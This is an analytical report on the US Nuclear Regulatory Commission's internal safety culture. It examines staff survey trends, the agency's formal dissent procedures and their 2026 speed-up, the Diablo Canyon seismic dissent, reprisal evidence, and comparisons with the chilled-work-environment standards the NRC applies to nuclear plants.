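The Safety Index was among the highest-scoring categories, with 75 to 77 percent of answers favourable, according to figures from the NRC Office of the Inspector General. It had scored at least 80 percent in 2015, and scores on five of its questions had fallen significantly since then. The largest falls within the index since 2012 were in confidence that managers properly resolve reported safety issues and in the belief that the culture encourages people to raise concerns.

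Even after this decline, the NRC was probably still well above its 1998 starting point on some measures. Scores for management rose 20 points from 1998 to 2005 and another 7 to 9 points by 2012. A fall of 12 points between 2012 and 2020 would leave confidence in management slightly below its 2005 level and roughly 15 points above 1998. This estimate is rough because the contractor changed the questions along the way, but it suggests that the agency lost most of its gains since 2002 without reaching a new low.

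### Managers, staff and inspectors

In every survey since 2002, senior managers have described a healthier agency than the people who work for them. The 2005 report has the fullest figures. Adding each group's published difference to the agency average gives these scores:

| Category, 2005 | Senior managers (56) | Middle managers (101) | Line managers (349) | Non-supervisors (1,746) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
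| Management leadership | 87% | 81% | 65% | 57% |
| Quality Focus | 84% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Differing professional opinions programme | 88% | 82% | 64% | 52% |

Senior managers and staff differed by 36 points on the dissent programme. Line managers, who supervise staff directly, held views much closer to those of staff than to those of senior managers.

The reports tend to understate this divide because they compare each group with the agency as a whole. Non-supervisors made up more than three-quarters of respondents in 2005, so their scores could not be far from an average based mostly on their own answers. In 2020, non-supervisors scored below the average in all 13 categories, but the difference was significant in only two, Differing Views Processes and Working Environment. Senior and middle managers scored at least 10 points above the average in every category except Engagement.

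It is unclear whether the divide is a warning sign. The contractor has usually said, including in 2020, that most organisations show the same pattern. But in 2005 it wrote that it would expect single-digit differences for senior people and that gaps as large as the NRC's were unusual, and in 2020 it also remarked that non-supervisors seemed to have "an altogether different view of the Agency". Even if the pattern is normal, it matters in practice for a regulator because the people with the power to fix a problem are the least likely to report seeing it.

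Scores varied by grade as well as rank. GG-13 and GG-14 employees, in the middle of the agency's hierarchy, had the lowest scores in 2020, as in earlier surveys, although the gap seemed to be narrowing. In 2005, 35 percent of GG-14 employees said that management did not trust the judgement of people at their level.

Employees in grades GG-7 to GG-12 scored 10 points below the agency average on Differing Views Processes in 2020. The contractor called this an area to address, but the low score may be partly because these employees were unfamiliar with the processes. In 2005, GG-11 and GG-12 employees scored 8 points below average on the dissent programme, and the contractor attributed the gap to the number who chose the question mark as their answer. It did not publish a similar breakdown for 2020.

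In 2015, resident inspectors scored higher than other employees in 12 of 16 categories, though none of the differences was significant. In 2020 they scored lower in 10 of 13 categories and were more than 10 points below the agency average on both Management and Organizational Change. Engineers had the most favourable results of any occupation in 2015, significantly above average in four categories, but their results were mixed in 2020. Lawyers were the most favourable that year, and scientists were the least favourable, scoring below average in 12 of 13 categories.

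Results also varied by office in 2020. Region I was significantly above the agency average in 11 of 13 categories, while Region II, the information technology office and the Office of Enforcement scored significantly low. The Office of Enforcement was below average in every category and significantly so on the Safety Index. All these offices belonged to the same shrinking agency, so local conditions must have affected how employees felt about it.

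### Why did scores fall in 2020?

Employees may have answered less favourably because they saw safety losing its priority, which is the more worrying explanation. A more ordinary one is that they disliked working for an agency with fewer staff, fewer promotions and constant reorganisation, and so answered less favourably on every subject.

In focus groups held in late 2019, some participants said that the NRC had no safety culture at all and that its current initiatives were making matters worse. Participants were significantly concerned that the new risk-informed methods would weaken the agency's focus on safety. They worried that new procedures would cut the number of inspections and so make good reviews harder, and they wanted to understand the emphasis on reducing regulation. Some leaders thought that tighter schedules might lead staff to disagree about safety risks.

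Other participants thought the safety culture was strong, and most said the agency produced high-quality work. Few saw major risks in the new review methods. Their complaints were often about working life. They feared layoffs, saw few career opportunities and said they could not build trust with leaders who moved on about every 18 months. Leaders described long-serving technical experts who resisted any change to familiar procedures. The leaders also admitted that they had not clearly explained why the agency needed to change.

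Some passages in these summaries repeat the 2015 report almost word for word, including the statement that some participants thought the safety culture was strong, so the passages that changed are more informative. In 2015 the critics said only that working conditions and initiatives did not always support a full safety culture, but by 2020 some were saying that there was no safety culture. Other complaints had eased. Participants in 2015 complained of severe understaffing, while the view in 2020 was that staffing was about right for the moment. The 2020 summary also did not include the most common complaint about quality from 2015, that managers cared more about meeting metrics.

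The pattern of the scores suggests that discontent was the main cause. Human Capital fell by far the most, though some of that fall may have been staff accurately reporting poor retention, since the agency had lost nearly a quarter of its workforce. The Safety Index fell much less. Answers on safety and morale are closely correlated in this survey, so a general drop in morale would produce a modest fall in the index.

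The results by length of service fit the same pattern. Employees with 4 to 14 years at the agency were among the least favourable in 2020. They had joined between about 2005 and 2016, many of them during the boom, and their prospects had since shrunk. The contractor noted that mid-career staff are often the least satisfied at other organisations too, but the NRC had been an exception in 2009.

Discontent does not explain the whole decline. Scores for Quality Focus and Differing Views Processes had already fallen by 2015, when the agency still compared well with other employers. The shift among resident inspectors and engineers by 2020 also suggests that more than discontent was involved, because these employees are well placed to judge whether a new inspection or review method is sound. The contractor wrote that scores often fall in organisations going through major change, but that the NRC's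 had fallen further than it would typically expect.

The 13-point drop on whether management decisions fit the mission is the most ambiguous result. An engineer who thought faster reviews endangered the public would have answered unfavourably, but so might an accountant who did not believe any of the reasons given for a reorganisation. The even larger drop in how well informed staff felt about the agency's plans suggests that poor communication was at least part of the problem.

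The low ranking of the risk-informed initiative among employees' worries seems to be only weak evidence against the safety explanation. The 18 percent who chose it were still about 380 people, and the share among reactor engineers could have been far higher, because the respondents included lawyers, accountants and administrative staff who would never carry out a technical review.

The contractor could have tested this by comparing the change since 2015 among employees whose work the new methods affected with the change among everyone else, but the published report has no such comparison. The contractor also lacked an unbroken series of answers on risk-informed regulation. The 2002 and 2005 surveys had a category largely about that subject, but the contractor removed it in 2009 on the grounds that risk-based methods were by then a mature part of the NRC's work.

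## How NRC staff can formally disagree, and what happened to those who did

Most of the employees who rated the NRC's dissent procedures in these surveys can never have used them. Staff start the formal procedures about ten times a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). An employee who disagrees with a decision is supposed to talk to a supervisor first, and the NRC expects that conversation to settle most disputes. If it doesn't, there are three channels:

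| | Open door | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | At any time | Before the NRC issues a document | After the NRC has established a position |
| Who can file | Any employee | Employees who write, contribute to or review the document | Employees and contractors |
| Who reviews | The manager the employee approaches | A coordinator | A panel, normally of three |
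| Who decides | Nobody has to | A senior manager above the person signing the document | The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy |
| Appeal | None | None, but the employee can file a DPO later | To the EDO or the Commission, for employees only |
| What becomes public | Normally nothing | The form, if the employee asks and managers agree | The case file, if the submitter asks and managers agree |

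The NRC revised both formal procedures in March 2026, mainly to make them faster. Nuclear News reported no change to the rules on who files, reviews and decides, which come from the NRC's directives of 2020 and 2023.

### The open door

Under the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), any employee can take a work-related concern to any manager, up to a commissioner or the Chairman, without their supervisor's approval. The manager should try to understand the concern, answer questions and, where practical, help resolve it. There is no deadline and no formal decision. A commissioner may ask for the subject in advance, because commissioners also rule on legal disputes and may have to avoid discussing a pending case.

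An employee can also take a safety concern straight to an advisory committee, such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the Commission independent technical advice. The committee passes the concern to the responsible office director or regional administrator.

Managers should normally honour a request for confidentiality, but they may reveal the employee's name if they need to do so to explain the concern or check the information, or if the law requires it. Those exceptions could cover many technical disputes, since often only a few people have worked on the issue and the details alone would identify the employee. Telling one commissioner may also mean telling all five, because by law they must all have full access to information.

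### Non-concurrence

Before the NRC issues a document, such as an inspection report, it sends the draft to selected employees for concurrence. Those who concur accept that the content in their area is accurate and the overall approach is appropriate. An employee who refuses can file a non-concurrence, under a procedure the NRC (2020) set out in a directive that November.

The document's author, contributors and reviewers can use the procedure, as can anyone else on the concurrence list. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors cannot use it. The procedure does not cover documents about personnel matters, which the NRC defines to include reorganisations.

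The employee notifies their supervisor and the official who will sign the document, then fills in a form stating the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and any alternatives. The differing views programme manager checks that the case is eligible and may attempt a "rapid resolution", usually a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker. If the two agree on how to proceed, the employee can withdraw the form. Otherwise the supervisor adds comments and may join the non-concurrence.

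An approver, normally the senior executive above the document's signer in the same chain of command, then takes charge and chooses a coordinator, who is supposed to be neutral. The coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, consults the others involved and, if the employee has asked for a written evaluation, drafts one. The objection and the response go back to everyone on the concurrence list, and people who have already concurred can change their minds. This is probably the procedure's most useful step, because every colleague who approved the draft sees an objection that one manager might have dismissed.

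Except in rare cases, the signer must wait for the approver's decision before issuing the document. The employee cannot appeal the decision but can raise the same objection as a differing professional opinion (DPO) once the document has been issued. In the meantime, the employee must do any work the decision requires.

A document does not always show that an employee objected to it. If the employee eventually concurs, the NRC keeps the form but the document does not mention the dispute. If the employee does not concur, managers decide whether the document should mention it. The form must accompany any document that goes to the EDO or the Commission, so the agency's leaders should see the objection even when the public cannot. In one paper to the commissioners on reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff disclosed that someone had non-concurred over a screening process but put the objection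 and the response in a non-public enclosure.

An employee can also ask to be removed from a document's concurrence list. The NRC then takes the employee's name off the official copy, and the supervisor must tell the signer and the other reviewers about the disagreement. The agency does not treat this as a non-concurrence, so the number of filings understates how often employees refuse to endorse a document.

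### Differing professional opinions

A DPO challenges a position that the NRC has already adopted. In its directive on the programme, the NRC (2023) allowed challenges on technical, legal or policy matters, including administrative ones, provided they relate to the agency's mission. The submitter cannot be anonymous, but a manager or the programme manager can file for an employee who wants to keep their name from the others involved.

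The programme manager screens the submission and may again attempt a rapid resolution. If that fails, the NRC sets up a panel, normally of three members, including one from a list the submitter may supply. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, usually from outside the office handling the case, and can never be the submitter's immediate or second-line supervisor. Panel members should have no authority over the submitter and, as far as possible, no part in forming the disputed position. The EDO must approve any departure from these rules.

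The panel and the submitter agree on a summary of the issues. The panel reads the records, interviews people and writes a report. It can consult outside experts, such as national laboratory staff. The panel should not consider the submitter's qualifications or possible motives.

But the panel only advises. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This arrangement is practical in that the official has the authority to change the position, but it also means that they judge a challenge to their own organisation's work. No one from outside that organisation makes a decision unless the case is appealed.

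An employee has 15 business days to appeal. The EDO hears appeals that concern the offices under the EDO, and the Commission hears the rest. Neither has to appoint a new panel, and their decisions are final. Contractors cannot appeal.

When a case closes, the submitter can ask managers to consider releasing the file. The official who decided the DPO also makes the final decision on which parts to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers if necessary. Employees can usually read closed cases on an internal website. Anyone can request a file under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC must keep each one for 30 years.

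### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

One of the best-known DPOs concerned earthquakes at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns on the California coast. Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there. In 2011, after the discovery of the Shoreline fault just offshore, PG&E reported new estimates of the shaking that three nearby faults could cause. The estimated peak accelerations were about 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

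The plant's original design basis required it to shut down safely after an earthquake of 0.4 g. After geologists found the larger Hosgri fault during construction, PG&E also had to evaluate the plant for an earthquake of 0.75 g. The new estimates were above 0.4 g but below 0.75 g.

Peck argued that the Hosgri evaluation had used less conservative methods and assumptions, so passing it did not show that the plant's equipment would meet the stricter criteria attached to the 0.4 g earthquake. He concluded that PG&E had not demonstrated that the equipment was operable in the sense its licence required, though he did not predict that the plant would fail in an earthquake. He thought the NRC should have the reactors shut down until PG&E demonstrated operability or obtained a change to the licence.

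Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012 and a DPO in July 2013. The panel rejected his main argument, accepted the Hosgri evaluation as a suitable benchmark and found no immediate safety problem. The responsible office director agreed. Peck appealed, and in September 2014 the EDO, Mark Satorius, upheld the decision. The Associated Press had reported on the DPO that August, and the NRC released the case file. The reactors kept running, and Peck still worked for the NRC, by then teaching at its training centre in Tennessee.

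Both sides worked from the same estimates but disagreed about which evaluation the licence required PG&E to use. Peck got an expert review, a written answer and an appeal, but NRC officials made every decision. The process took about 14 months.

### The push for faster decisions

Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to resolve a DPO in 135 business days and an appeal in another 77, or about ten months in all. In 2026 it cut the target for a DPO to 11 to 21 business days. Non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. Nuclear News did not mention a new target for appeals.

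The NRC plans to save time by checking whether it has already dealt with the same issue and by letting the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else. A new screening tool ranks each case by its safety significance, so that the most important get the most resources. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the agency to make sure any effect on its decisions and schedules was "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The EDO, Mike King, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

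Former NRC officials had recommended something similar. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, reported on a workshop and interviews organised by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors. Participants considered the dissent procedures essential to the agency's safety culture but wanted faster decisions, more ways to settle disputes without escalating them, and responses scaled to safety significance. Lutz and Cole listed 26 former positions, 20 of which were commissioner, executive or manager posts. Only a few, such as engineer or risk analyst, were jobs whose holders would be more likely to file a dissent than to answer one.

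A faster process also helps dissenters. Peck waited more than a year for a final answer while the reactors kept running. Staff who can set aside their other work may also do a better review. But the NRC had tried the new process on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. A DPO panel previously had 75 business days just to write its report, so a complex seismic or engineering dispute would be much harder to review in 21 days.

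A more basic problem with the screening tool is that safety significance is often the point in dispute. An employee who believes the agency has underestimated a risk most needs a full review when the screener has underestimated it too. Outsiders could judge the tool better by reading the dissents it ranks low. In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the ranking members of the House and Senate appropriations subcommittees on energy and water, asked the NRC for all dissents filed over the changes made under Executive Order 14300.

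### What the people who dissented reported

In October 2010 the Inspector General's office published an audit of the non-concurrence process. Some employees had complained that their performance ratings fell because they had filed non-concurrences. According to the NRC's reprisal study, the auditors confirmed that in several instances an employee received a lower score in the rating period right after filing, but they could not establish a direct link between the filing and the lower score.

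Ratings can fall for many reasons, and high ratings have more room to fall. A better test would have compared the filers with similar colleagues who had not filed, though there were too few cases for even that to be conclusive. The auditors did think the lower ratings helped explain why some staff saw a stigma in using the process, and they warned that the stigma could spread and make employees reluctant to file.

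The NRC's Office of Enforcement later asked the dissenters themselves. It sent anonymous, voluntary surveys to employees whose non-concurrences had closed between 2007 and the end of 2013, and to those whose DPOs had closed between 2005 and the end of 2013. The agency published results for non-concurrence in June 2014, after Senator Edward Markey cited them at a hearing. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* gave these figures:

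| What respondents reported after a non-concurrence | Share |
|---|---:|
| Poor performance reviews | 75% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
| Being passed over for promotion | 25% |
| That the NRC had fully considered their views before deciding | 32% |

These are respondents' own accounts. Government Executive wrote that three-quarters had received poor reviews, but according to the NRC, respondents were asked whether they believed that filing had harmed their evaluations. The magazine also reported that the Inspector General had substantiated several of the claims. The auditors had confirmed the lower ratings but not that dissent caused them.

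The groups were also very small. If 20 people had answered, for example, one different answer would have changed a result by 5 points. As in the staff-wide surveys, non-response could have biased the results in either direction. Still, the 32 percent figure is troubling whatever one concludes about reprisal, because the process exists mainly to get objections considered before a decision, and most respondents did not think that had fully happened.

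An NRC spokesman cited Joseph Giitter, the head of the agency's risk analysis division, as a counter-example. Giitter had filed a non-concurrence that January over the plan for handling second licence renewals, and he still had his job. His case shows that dissent need not end a career, but a division head has more standing than most of the engineers who might file a non-concurrence.

The Office of Enforcement repeated the surveys in 2016 for cases that had closed since the start of 2014. A smaller share of those who had filed non-concurrences believed that their evaluations had suffered. However, some still said they had been excluded from work activities or had lost opportunities for career development, and some of the few DPO submitters who replied had similar complaints. Response rates fell for both groups, and the NRC could not explain why. The improvement could therefore reflect better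 treatment or a change in who answered.

The size of the improvement is not public. When the NRC released its reprisal study to David Lochbaum in 2018, it blacked out the survey percentages, the response rates and the number of people surveyed. It denied his appeal, explaining that the groups were very small, many of the dissenters' names were already public and it had promised them anonymity. If "all" or "none" of the DPO submitters had given a particular answer, anyone who knew their names would know what each had said.

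That is a good reason to withhold results from a handful of DPO submitters. It is less convincing for the first non-concurrence survey, because the agency appears to have published the same percentages in 2014. Lochbaum also pointed out that all NRC staff could open the uncensored study on the agency's document system. The NRC replied that its employees must follow rules on sensitive information. Those rules prevent public disclosure, but they do not keep the answers from the managers and colleagues a dissenter might fear.

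The NRC also argued that the uncensored narrative met the public interest and that releasing the figures would discourage candour in future surveys. But the narrative says only that "many" submitters believed they had suffered some negative consequence. Without the figures, readers cannot tell how common such experiences were or how much that changed.

### Five reports in three years

The problem looks much smaller when measured by official complaints. For the reprisal study, the Office of Enforcement asked the Inspector General, the agency's lawyers, the human resources and civil rights offices, and the employees' union how many reports of reprisal for raising mission-related concerns they had received. The NRC concluded that there appeared to have been five in three years.

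Five is unreliable even as a count of complaints. The Office of Enforcement had asked for totals rather than names, so it could have counted one person several times if a complaint moved between offices. It could also have missed complaints of reprisal filed as part of a claim of age or sex discrimination. The office could not find out how the five cases ended. No one at the NRC kept a central record, and employees had no specific duty to report reprisal.

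Five reports in three years is few for a workforce of more than 3,000, but not necessarily for the group most at risk. An NRC poster charts non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that ends at 25 a year. If staff had filed 20 formal dissents a year, and all five reports had come from people who filed them, there would have been one report for every 12 dissents. But the NRC could not say how many of the five had used a formal channel.

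The number of people who suffered reprisal and told nobody could be much larger. The NRC had no hard data on why employees might stay silent, but it suggested they feared that they would not be believed, that nothing would be done, or that they would face further retaliation. They might also doubt that the process was independent, since the Inspector General could refer a complaint to the same managers it concerned. Some kinds of reprisal had no obvious complaints procedure. For example, the agency's anti-harassment policy covered harassment over race, sex, age and similar characteristics, but not harassment by colleagues for raising a safety concern. The union thought that grievances over reprisal might be increasing.

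The law may also protect NRC employees less well than workers at the plants they regulate. A plant worker can take a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor under the Energy Reorganization Act. But according to the department's guidance, sovereign immunity, which limits legal claims against the government, probably barred it from investigating such complaints against the NRC. In 2017 the NRC removed references to the Act's protection from its staff training because the law was unsettled. Its employees can still go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers.

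The survey and the complaint count do not contradict each other. Some employees may believe a poor rating was punishment but be unable to prove it, or may have proof but expect a complaint to make things worse. Others may have wrongly blamed an ordinary setback on their dissent. Reviewers could tell these cases apart only by examining them individually, including those that never became complaints.

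The NRC has since made it easier to count the reprisal complaints that employees file. Under its 2023 directive, the Inspector General's office will make reasonable efforts to tell the Office of Enforcement, on request, how many allegations of reprisal it has received, investigated and substantiated. The human resources office runs a separate procedure that employees can use for complaints of retaliation over safety concerns.

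## Whether staff feel free to speak up, and how that compares with the standard set for nuclear plants

Few NRC employees file formal dissents and even fewer report reprisal, so the best evidence of how the whole workforce feels about speaking up comes from surveys of all staff. Employees' answers improved a great deal between the 1990s and 2009 and then levelled off, and some had got worse by 2015. About one employee in five still thought that speaking up could lead to reprisal, which is roughly the level of fear at which the NRC starts to worry about a nuclear plant.

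### Answers on speaking up since 1994

The earliest figures come from 1994, when the NRC surveyed all its employees about its process for differing professional opinions (DPOs). Only 25 percent of respondents found the agency's climate favourable for using the process, while 40 percent did not and 33 percent had no opinion. According to the NRC, some believed filing a DPO was "suicidal to your career". Respondents also thought the agency's culture discouraged people from exposing errors in its earlier decisions, although DPOs are meant to expose such errors.

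The Inspector General's surveys later asked more general questions. Each figure in this table is the share of favourable answers:

| Question | Earlier score | 2015 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most of the time it is safe to speak up in the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 73% (2012) | 68% |
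| My office or region's management tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |
| I would be willing to use a formal dissent channel | 69% (2012) | about 62% |

Most of these figures appear in the NRC's 2018 study of reprisal. The 2012 score for formal channels comes from *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), a blog post about the Inspector General's results. The 2012 score for raising any concern is the later score plus the 5-point fall that the NRC reported.

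The first two scores rose by 32 and 27 points, but neither changed significantly after 2009. Employees therefore gained most of their confidence while the agency was growing and nearly every other score was rising. The third and fourth scores both fell significantly after 2012.

The wording of the questions probably explains some of the differences in the answers, because "most of the time" allows for exceptions that "any concern" rules out. At least 9 percent of respondents must have agreed with the first statement in 2015 but not the third. Perhaps they would speak up in an ordinary meeting but could think of a subject they would avoid.

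Most of the staff who were not sure they could speak freely still believed the agency was committed to safety. In the same survey, 94 percent agreed that the NRC's commitment to public safety was apparent in its daily work, while 32 percent did not agree that they could raise any concern without fear. At least 26 percent of respondents must therefore have been in both groups. Only 58 percent thought the agency gave employees positive recognition for raising concerns.

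Views in the focus groups held before the 2015 survey were more negative. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, most participants thought the non-concurrence process existed only to document disagreements. They feared that disagreeing with a manager could, and probably would, harm their careers. In late 2019, opinion was more mixed. Some participants, especially in the regions, said they could take concerns to managers freely, while others said the agency encouraged people to raise concerns but that doing so still carried a stigma.

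In its 2020 report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General did not discuss either of the two oldest questions, so it is unclear whether their scores fell with the rest. The nearest equivalent is the Working Environment category, which includes raising concerns and scored 69 percent. Employees still felt free to approach their supervisors and comfortable disagreeing with co-workers, but the share who believed the agency's culture encourages people to raise concerns had fallen sharply since 2012.

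The contrast suggests that employees' doubts are mainly about people further up the hierarchy. In an October 2014 assessment, the NRC had also found that most employees were comfortable offering a differing view to peers, supervisors and managers, but became less comfortable as the manager's rank increased.

### Fear of the formal channels

The 2015 survey asked employees whether they would use the non-concurrence process or the DPO programme "in appropriate circumstances". About 62 percent would and about 15 percent would not (13 percent for non-concurrence and 16 percent for DPOs). The remaining 23 percent or so were unsure. Those who would refuse could tick several reasons, including that the process was difficult to use or was not independent enough. Of this group, 82 percent ticked fear of negative consequences. As a share of everyone who answered, that is

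0.15 × 0.82 ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent, which is some 315 people.

This is a minimum, because the survey did not ask the unsure employees for their reasons. If they shared the same fears at the same rate, the share would be (0.15 + 0.23) × 0.82, or about 31 percent. That is probably too high, since many may have been accountants or administrative staff who had never thought about filing a technical dissent.

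Between 2012 and 2015, the share of staff willing to use these channels fell by about 7 percentage points. The share who would refuse barely changed, so most of the change was towards uncertainty. An agency that wants staff to use the channels should probably care about that, even if nobody became more afraid.

The NRC also wrote that about a third of employees believed the formal channels had a negative effect on careers and that about half did not know. The first figure is probably a mistake. The survey asked employees whether they agreed that each channel had *no* negative effect, and according to Lochbaum, only 18 percent thought in 2012 that the DPO programme had a negative effect. A rise to a third in three years would have been one of the largest changes in the survey, and the NRC did not mention one. It seems more likely that a third of employees saw no harm to careers, half did not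 know and about a sixth thought there was harm. The uncertainty is still a problem, because employees who cannot tell whether a dissent will damage their careers have a good reason not to file one.

In 2015, 20 percent of respondents (about 510 people) said that during the past year they had heard of someone who experienced a negative reaction after raising a differing view. This is only weak evidence of how often such reactions occur. Those respondents could all have heard about the same case or about hundreds of separate ones, and some of the stories may have been wrong.

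The NRC nonetheless took such stories seriously. Its study treats the perception of reprisal as being as important as the reality, because a story that becomes "office lore" can silence people who have never suffered reprisal themselves. For example, an employee might decide that a supervisor cancelled their training because they kept disagreeing, when the real reason was the budget. Colleagues who believe the employee's explanation may keep quiet.

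The share of respondents who agreed that managers try to prevent retaliation fell from 57 to 49 percent, which is also hard to interpret. Thirty-six percent did not know, which the NRC considered reasonable because most employees would not see such efforts. Only about 15 percent disagreed, but managers had evidently not convinced about half of respondents that they were trying.

### The government-wide survey

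The Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) provides a partial check on these results. The US Office of Personnel Management runs it every year across the federal government and lets agencies add their own questions.

One standard question is whether employees can disclose a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal. At the NRC, 75 percent agreed in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and 73 percent in 2016. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the share who disagreed rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2015.

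The NRC added a broader question about whether employees could raise "concerns or different opinions" without fear of negative consequences. In 2016, 65 percent agreed that they could and 20 percent disagreed. A year later the figures were 69 and 17 percent. The response rate rose from 62 to 76 percent over that year, so some of the improvement may have come from a change in who answered.

The 69 percent is close to the 68 percent who told the Inspector General's contractor in 2015 that they could raise any concern without fear. This agreement is reassuring because the two surveys had different sponsors and somewhat different questions. However, both were voluntary, so both could have missed employees who were too frightened to take part.

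In both 2016 and 2017, employees were more confident about reporting lawbreaking than about offering a different opinion, although most disagreements inside a regulator are about judgement. The difference makes sense because whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, and a violation is usually easier to demonstrate than a flaw in someone's engineering judgement.

The NRC also surveys employees who leave. Among respondents who left between January 2014 and March 2017, 7 percent named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision. They risked less by being candid than current staff did, though some would still have wanted a good reference.

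### The question nobody had asked

The NRC's reprisal study of January 2018 identified a basic gap in all this evidence. The agency had asked its whole workforce about the climate, their willingness to dissent and what they had heard, but never whether they believed they had suffered reprisal themselves. It could therefore estimate how many employees were afraid, but not how many were afraid because of something that had happened to them.

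The NRC said its data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment, but that there was "room for improvement". That is a fair reading, but the data could hardly have been conclusive either way without the missing question.

The NRC knew much more about other kinds of mistreatment, and about retaliation at the companies it regulates, than about retaliation against its own employees for raising safety concerns. It received an average of 19 formal complaints a year of discrimination under equal employment laws, and about 30 harassment complaints, every one of which led to an inquiry. It also received about 150 allegations a year of discrimination at the sites it regulates, mostly from the employees and contractors of licensees, and carried out about 40 investigations. For its own employees who raised safety concerns, it had only an uncertain count of five reports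 in three years.

The study offered managers nine options but avoided calling them recommendations. One was to ask all employees whether they believed they had experienced reprisal and, if they had not reported it, why not. The study proposed including these questions in the 2018 FEVS and in the Inspector General's next survey, which was expected that year. That survey did not take place until 2020, and its categories still left out experiences of reprisal.

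A direct question would still measure only what employees believe. The study gives the example of a supervisor who wants to lower an employee's communication rating because the employee's non-concurrence was badly written. The supervisor might see this as an ordinary appraisal, but the employee would almost certainly see it as punishment. Under another of the nine options, a panel of experienced staff would advise on such cases before the supervisor acted. The panel would check whether the employee's other documents were also badly written and, if they were not, might advise against the lower rating.

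The staff group behind the study disagreed on some of the options. Several members thought an advisory panel, a new policy against reprisal and more training were unnecessary.

### The charge of a double standard

Critics from opposite sides of the nuclear debate have argued that the NRC would not meet the standard it sets for nuclear plants. In April 2012 Fred Upton, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, and 23 other members of Congress wrote to the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko. They compared a series of events at the agency with the warning signs it looks for at plants and concluded that, under the same scrutiny, the NRC "would receive a Chilling Effect Letter". They added that the agency did not appear to have a similar procedure for holding itself accountable. *Congressman Upton to Chairman Jaczko* (2012), a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes both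 passages.

The letter came during a public feud between Chairman Jaczko and the other four commissioners, so its signers may have been more interested in him than in the staff. Their point about procedure still holds, because no one is responsible for sending the NRC such a letter.

Lochbaum set out the fullest version of the argument in his 2017 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which usually criticises the NRC for being too lenient with the industry. He listed plants where the NRC had intervened over safety culture and gave figures for how many workers were afraid:

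| Plant and year | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Millstone, 1997 | 11% knew co-workers who would not use the employee concerns programme; 39% knew co-workers who had suffered for raising concerns |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | 7% could not raise concerns without fear; 8% had suffered harassment, retaliation or similar treatment; 15% knew co-workers who had |
| Salem and Hope Creek, 2003 | 6% could not use the employee concerns programme without fear |
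| San Onofre, 2010 | 25% thought managers would retaliate against anyone who took concerns to the NRC |

Lochbaum argued that fear at the NRC was comparable to fear at these plants, and sometimes greater, so it deserved the same response. He wanted Congress to provide the outside pressure by holding hearings and questioning nominees to the Commission about its safety culture.

One weakness of the comparison is that the NRC usually acted for reasons other than these percentages. At Davis-Besse, workers discovered in March 2002 that leaking coolant had corroded nearly six inches of the reactor vessel head, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick. The 2003 figures date from the long shutdown that followed. By the time of the 1997 survey at Millstone, all three reactors had been shut since early 1996, and the NRC had already ordered independent oversight of how the company handled employees'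 concerns. At Salem and Hope Creek, the NRC was worried about decisions to keep reactors running with broken safety equipment. These plants had serious physical or managerial problems as well as frightened workers, and some had already begun to recover when the surveys took place.

San Onofre fits the argument better. The NRC wrote to the plant's owner after a rise in allegations from workers in several departments, and the 25 percent figure came from the NRC's own interviews. Davis-Besse also partly supports the argument. By late 2003 its owner had replaced the damaged reactor head and finished other repairs, but, as Lochbaum pointed out, the NRC kept the plant shut until the following spring because the safety culture had not improved enough.

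Comparison is also difficult because the questions differ. At Davis-Besse, 7 percent of workers reported that they could not raise concerns without fear. In other results from the same period, 21 percent disagreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, and only 70 percent felt free to raise concerns with management. The share of workers at a single plant who were afraid or unsure could be 7 percent or 30 percent, depending on the question.

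In 2015 Lochbaum compared the 70 percent who felt free to raise concerns with Davis-Besse's management to the 69 percent of NRC employees who would use the formal dissent channels. But filing a formal dissent is a much bigger step than telling a manager about a problem, so this comparison probably makes the NRC look worse than it was.

Davis-Besse's workers were asked whether they had suffered retaliation themselves, a question the NRC had not asked its own staff. This seems to be the clearest double standard in the record. In October 2026 the NRC was still holding licensees to account. It sent Holtec a chilling effect letter with NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an inspection report that found a chilled work environment in two departments.

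Lochbaum made a different argument in 2018, based on the definitions in the NRC's reprisal study. Under those definitions, a chilling effect is a perception that the agency suppresses, discourages or punishes concerns, and a work environment is chilled when that perception is not isolated. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC was chilled by its own definition, since the surveys showed that many employees had this perception. That follows if the definition is applied literally, but almost any large employer would then probably count as chilled. One percent of the respondents to the 2015 survey would be about 25 people, and it is hard to imagine a large employer where fewer people than that had such fears.

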